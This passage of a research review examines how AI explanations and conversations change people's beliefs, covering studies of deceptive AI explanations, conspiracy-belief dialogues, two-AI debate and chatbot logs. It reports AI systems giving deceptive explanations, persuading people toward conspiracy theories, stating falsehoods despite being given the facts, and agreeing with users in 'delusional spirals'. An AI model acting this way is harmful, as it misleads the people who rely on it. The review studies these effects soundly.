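All four effects are statistically significant. Most of the influence came from the verdict alone, and the explanation added a little under half as much. The figures for true headlines are surprisingly large, totaling 2.4 of the 4 points on the scale. They come from a regression with interaction terms, so they may measure how much the effects on true headlines differ from those on false ones. If so, the effects on true headlines would be about −1.0 and −0.4, which are more plausible. Either way, the explanations made the wrong verdicts more persuasive.

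Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, but the changes could be larger simply because people's initial ratings were closer to the truth. If someone correctly gives a true headline a 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3. Comparing verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem, so it provides better evidence.

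Some of the explanations were logically invalid: the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. Suppose an AI argues that a mayor has resigned, on the grounds that the press has criticized her. The criticism may be real, but it does not show that she resigned. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

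Danry and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations. If exactly half were invalid, the extra effect of 0.32 on false headlines would be the average of about 0.5 for valid explanations and 0.15 for invalid ones. Invalid explanations would then add little to the verdict's effect, but the verdict would still mislead people. Kim and colleagues similarly found that people still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with self-contradictory explanations.

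When the AI gave a deceptive explanation, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the subject believed false headlines slightly more, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. However, participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may also have made them feel that they knew more. The experiment did not test what they actually knew, so it does not conflict with Palod and colleagues' finding that people who said they knew the solution to an exam problem judged the AI's answer well.

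People who reported more trust in AI were more easily misled by a verdict without an explanation, but adding an explanation did not affect them significantly more than it affected others. This fits Sperber and colleagues' point that an argument can persuade people who do not trust the speaker. Such persuasion is useful when the explanation is right, but half the explanations in this experiment were wrong. Scores on a test of whether people stop to question their first answer did not significantly predict who resisted the deceptive explanations.

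An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included about 600 people who judged trivia. One of its examples wrongly counts the statement that an airplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, because flight recorders are orange. The published results do not rely on the trivia questions.

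### What users say they relied on

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked more than 200 people what they based their trust in an AI's answers on. Most named the explanation itself, and fewer named the AI system or the facts behind the answer. Participants reported almost as much trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in correct answers with sound ones.

People can be mistaken about what influences them, though. Nahar and colleagues' participants were supposed to judge the logic of the comments, and many would presumably have said that they did, but they rated the same fallacies 0.8 points higher when these were labeled as human than when they were labeled as AI. Users who say they rely on an explanation may still be judging it partly by its source.

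### Expectations carried from one task to another

Many people use the same AI assistant for different tasks, although it may be much better at some than at others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people adjust their expectations when they change tasks. In 30 trials each, 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with the help of a simulated AI whose accuracy differed by task. Participants estimated this accuracy as they went along and decided whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own.

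People carried over part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A person who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's tended to start the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People accepted the AI's output mainly according to how accurate they believed it was.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start again with each task. But systems that do well at one task often do well at others, so it is reasonable to carry over some of what one has learned. In the experiment, people carried over about a third of a difference, which could be too much or too little depending on how closely the system's abilities are related.

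Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. The correct change depends on how sure they were of their first estimate. Suppose Alice expects an assistant to get 70% of its answers right, and is as sure of this as if she had seen it get 7 out of 10 right. She then sees it get 5 out of 10 right. Her estimate should fall to 60%, as if she had seen 12 correct answers out of 20. If she updates only half as much, it falls to 65%. But if she had started out as sure as if she had seen 21 correct answers out of 30, 65% would be right, because the combined total would be 26 out of 40. People who seem to update too little may therefore be neglecting the evidence, or they may have been surer at the start than the researchers assumed.

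People can also carry expectations from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found little carryover between tasks. They report that people's trust depended mainly on the current explanation, although it gradually declined when people repeatedly noticed misleading ones. The two studies may have measured different things. Biswas and colleagues asked how accurate the AI was in general, while Fan and colleagues measured trust task by task, which is closer to acceptance of a single answer. Alice could carry over a general opinion of her assistant and still judge each explanation mostly by its content.

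### Whether implausible explanations lower trust

In the Bayesian model of source reliability, a claim that listeners find implausible can make them trust its source less but still believe the claim more than they did before. Collins and colleagues tested this link in experiments with simple messages. Without being prompted, participants changed their view of a source's reliability depending on how expected its claim was. They also weighed claims according to how reliable the source seemed. Both results support the model.

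The evidence from AI explanations is less direct. Fan and colleagues found that misleading explanations hardly reduced trust, but users may have found them as plausible as the sound ones. That would be consistent with the prediction, which concerns how plausible an explanation seems to the user. Danry and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end, after every participant had received a mixture of right and wrong verdicts, so their results cannot show whether any particular explanation lowered trust.

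Ballot and colleagues' chatbot told people that something they firmly believed was false, a claim they probably found implausible. People who thought the chatbot was an AI rated it as less neutral than people who thought it was a person, even though both groups debated the same model. The researchers consider whether people came to think worse of the AI because it argued against them. Without ratings from before the debate, it is impossible to tell whether that happened or whether people trusted the AI less from the start.

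DiGiuseppe and Robison come closest to having the data to test this prediction, because they asked people how much they trusted AI both before and after ChatGPT contradicted them. They used the answers to study the effect of their warnings, which lowered trust slightly. A simpler test would use only the people who read no warning. If their trust fell after the conversation and they also became less sure of their misconception, that would support the prediction.

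## Evidence from longer conversations with AI systems

In a conversation, a user can object to an explanation as well as accept or reject it. When the assistant tells Alice that Charlie has a coping strategy, she might reply that he complained of a sleepless night last week. Her reply gives the assistant more information about what she believes, so it can answer her objection instead of repeating a generic explanation. This could make her more likely to accept the explanation, or better at telling whether it is right.

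### Explanations that invite objections

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues turned model reconciliation, in which an AI corrects the user's picture of a task, into a conversation. Most earlier methods gave one explanation and needed a model of the user's beliefs in advance. The new method needs no such model, because users reveal their objections through the moves they make:

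- Query: the user asks why something is so.
- Support: the AI gives an argument for it.
- Refute: either side argues against something the other has said.
- Understand: either side acknowledges the other's position when it has nothing left to ask or answer.

Vasileiou and colleagues chose "understand" over "agree" because they want users to understand the AI's decision even if those users still reject it. Every conversation ends because neither side may repeat an argument and each has a finite list of beliefs. Vasileiou and colleagues also prove that every finished conversation succeeds, meaning the user can then derive the AI's conclusion.

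The proof depends on the definition of the user's revision. After the conversation, the user adds the AI's arguments and removes only as many earlier beliefs as consistency requires. The user therefore always adopts the explanation and makes a minimal change. In the paper's example, the AI leaves the user's last objection unanswered, and the revision deletes the rule that objection relied on. However, the belief base in this theory holds what the user thinks the AI believes, so Alice can learn that the assistant attributes Charlie's sleep to a coping strategy without believing it herself.

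In one experiment, 97 people tried to work out why a home robot called Roomie was offline. Of these, 49 got a single explanation, while the other 48 could pick follow-up questions from a menu. Everyone then took a four-question test. The people who could ask questions got 2.60 right on average, and the others got 0.30. Each question had four options, so guessing would have averaged 1.0. The single explanation evidently failed to correct the misleading description people had read at the start. For example, that description suggested that a flashing light meant the internet port was in use, when it really meant that the battery was low.

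The people who asked questions also read more information, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of asking from that of learning more. A third group that read all the answers at once would have settled this. The test measured whether people understood Roomie's account, not whether they believed it.

Users' objections could also change the AI's conclusion. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues propose systems that keep their arguments in a form users can edit. Such a system might recommend a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a disease that the drug treats. If a doctor adds that this patient cannot safely take the drug, the system recalculates and may recommend something else. The paper has no data from users.

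### Conversations about conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains an event as a secret plot by powerful people. Its believers already have an explanation, so to change their minds, an AI has to give them both facts that contradict it and a better explanation of the event.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether conversations with an AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought at the time that such beliefs met emotional needs and so resisted evidence. The two main experiments included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory, gave their reasons and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and instructed to argue against the theory. The others discussed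 an unrelated topic with the model.

In the first experiment, people who discussed their theory lost 16.8 points more confidence in it than the control group did, and 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference in lost confidence was 12.3 points. In the first experiment, average confidence among those who discussed their theory had hardly changed when the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months.

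A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI, and found that it could persuade people to believe the theory. A large change in belief therefore doesn't show that a conversation made people better at telling true claims from false ones. In the 2024 experiments, a few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control program. The AI did not significantly lower their confidence, but these participants made up only 1.2% of the sample, too few to show that people resist an AI when it is wrong.

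### What makes these conversations work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, and these were its main versions:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
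| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or arguments differed clearly from the original. In that version the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to feeling. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality could still help a little.

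Another version tested whether people doubted the theory itself or only their evidence for it. The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have reflected doubt about the evidence alone. When the researchers left the evidence out of the statement, confidence still fell by 13.3 points, so people had become less sure of the theory as well as their reasons for it.

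In the second experiment, 903 people discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, read a single message from it, or discussed something unrelated. Confidence in the theory fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated discussion. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Being able to object therefore seems to add fairly little. However, the single message responded to reasons the person had already written down.

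The effect was also somewhat larger among people who trusted AI more. In data pooled from three experiments, it grew by about 2 points for each additional point on a seven-point trust scale, but it was still almost 11 points among people with fairly low trust.

### Explaining events as they unfold

A language model can learn the well-known rebuttals to old conspiracy theories during training. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied two events that were too recent for the model to have learned rebuttals this way. This situation is closer to an AI explaining an anomaly, because the user wants to make sense of something surprising that has just happened.

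The first experiment began three days after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the shooting. Gemini 1.5 Pro's only information about the event was a summary by the researchers that separated confirmed facts, debunked claims and open questions. A second experiment, with 1,042 people, followed the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could also check facts on the web. Half of the participants discussed the event with Gemini, a quarter read a list of 15 facts about it, and a quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

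The conversation about the event lowered people's confidence in their own theory by 7.0 points more than the conversation about pets in the first experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the second. It lowered confidence by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts. The list alone therefore lowered confidence by only about 1 point, whereas the single tailored message in *Just the Facts* lowered it by about 10. The studies covered different theories, and the list did not argue for anything, but the comparison suggests that answering the belief a person holds matters more than the number of turns.

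Nobody knew why the gunman had shot at Trump, so Gemini could not explain his motive. It could point to ordinary security failures, but compared with conversations about older theories, it relied less on evidence and more on how little anyone knew. People became less sure of their own theory, but their trust in the official explanation did not change significantly. This is a partial exception to the idea that people revise their beliefs by finding a new explanation, because they lost some confidence in their theory without getting a full replacement. In the Kirk experiment, where Gemini had more to offer, trust in the official explanation rose by 5 points compared with the conversation about pets.

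In 34 cases in the second experiment, Gemini wrongly stated that nobody had murdered Kirk, even though it had been given the facts.

### Whether other beliefs change too

Suppose an AI persuades someone that the moon landing was real, and this person also believes that a secret group controls world events. Nothing in the conversation contradicts the second belief. If people give up only the beliefs they have to, this person should keep it.

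In the first of the 2024 experiments, participants also rated 15 widespread conspiracy theories. After the conversation about their own theory, their average belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by 3.1 points, while it rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Among theories that participants had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 points in the control group. A difference of about 5 points remained two months later.

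The experiments on unfolding events gave mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property, and the researchers questioned 270 of their original believers about it. Those who had discussed the first attempt with Gemini had about half the odds of thinking that most people would never learn the truth, but the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

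The researchers did register their plans for the Kirk experiment, and 872 believers returned about a month later. Gemini's earlier arguments had no significant effect on their conspiratorial beliefs about a recent shooting at a church in Michigan. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.5 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 2.4. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

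The 2024 result is evidence against the strictest form of minimal change. But people may hold several theories for a shared reason, such as a general rule that officials hide the truth. If the AI weakens their belief in that rule, their confidence in the other theories should fall too, just as Alice loses her belief about Diana when she drops her rule about worry.

Some of the AI's arguments also apply to many theories at once. In *Just the Facts*, for example, the AI argued that mistrust of billionaires is not evidence against them. Researchers could find out how a change in belief spreads from one theory to others by asking people, before and after the conversation, whether they accept the general rule.

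### Averages and null results

In Moore and colleagues' study of persuasive conversations, belief moved an average of about 23 points toward the AI's side, but people differed widely. Participants reported their belief after each of the AI's messages, and Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into two groups by how their answers changed. In a group of 44, belief had moved about 4 points toward the AI's side by the end. In the other 40, it had moved about 44 points, with a large early shift and then a partial return. The sorting method produces separate groups even when the real differences are gradual, so the division may be too neat.

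In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), 15 adults discussed claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election with ChatGPT, while 10 others discussed the best genre of music. The median change was zero on every measure. Several people could still have changed their minds considerably, because the median shows only the middle person's change.

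The sample was also too small to rule out an average effect as large as the one in earlier studies. The results in *Just the Facts* imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so an average based on 15 people could be off by about 11 points in either direction. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the same election. Conway also reports that ChatGPT drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which may have made its arguments less persuasive.

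### One adviser or two

In conversations about conspiracy theories, the AI argued for one side. Some researchers have proposed having two AI systems argue against each other, so that each can expose the other's mistakes while a person judges who is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in experiments with 507 people.

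The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between a true statement and a false one. The researchers made sure about half the participants in each condition started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. One group then questioned a single AI adviser, which defended one of the statements whether or not it was true. Another group read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement. Everyone then chose again.

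| What participants heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two advisers in debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The rise after the debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterward. At least 15 people must therefore have switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and more if anyone switched the other way.

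If the single adviser defended the true statement half of the time, accuracy near 50% shows only that people could not tell when to believe it, not that they ignored it.

The advantage of debate is less certain than it looks in the table. The people who read a debate started 10 points lower, so they had more mistakes to correct. Afterward, the two groups differed by about 9 points, which could easily be chance with groups this small. The difference is at least in the same direction as Palod and colleagues' results for explanations that argue both sides of a single answer.

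Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes related beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed might read a debate about American policy toward them in the 1970s. The researchers would then ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A person who had corrected only the belief about policy would have no reason to answer differently.

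In this version, 50.6% of about 89 people were right about the first statement and 58.4% were right about the new one. Accuracy was almost the same as when people answered about the statement under debate, so the researchers conclude that the benefit carries over. But the difference between the two versions could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% was not significantly better than chance. The debaters also had to argue in line with a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft had existed, so someone could have answered the new question correctly by remembering what one debater had said, without working out the general point.

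The most confident people were right more often. Among everyone who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it with others, 61% chose correctly, compared with 75% among the most confident quarter or so. Discussing the debate with others did not improve accuracy.

### Records of everyday conversations

These experiments lasted minutes, and the researchers chose what the AI would argue for. People who use chatbots on their own can return to the same subject for weeks. Moore and colleagues note that language models can contribute to "delusional spirals", in which a person's false beliefs grow over a series of conversations as the chatbot keeps supporting them.

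Researchers can use logs of longer conversations to see whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an explanation, whether the user objected, and whether the chatbot supplied new evidence or merely agreed. They can also see whether the user adopted the explanation. Suppose the chatbot tells Alice on Monday that Charlie has a coping strategy, and on Friday she asks it how Diana could learn the same strategy. Alice is applying the explanation to a new case unprompted, which is better evidence that she accepted it than a polite "that makes sense".

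But the log cannot show that the assistant's explanation caused her belief. Charlie may have told her about his coping strategy on Wednesday, or she may have suspected it all along and hinted at it in her question. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has already written, so a user whose belief is growing for other reasons will tend to get replies that fit it, and the log would look much the same as if the chatbot had created the belief. People also write things they do not believe, for instance when joking or testing the system.

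Logs from people who report harm also cannot show how often similar conversations end harmlessly. Even a representative set of logs would lack a control group, so it could not show what the same users would have believed without the chatbot. For a comparison, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that questions their explanations or one that tends to agree with them, and ask about their beliefs every week outside the chat.
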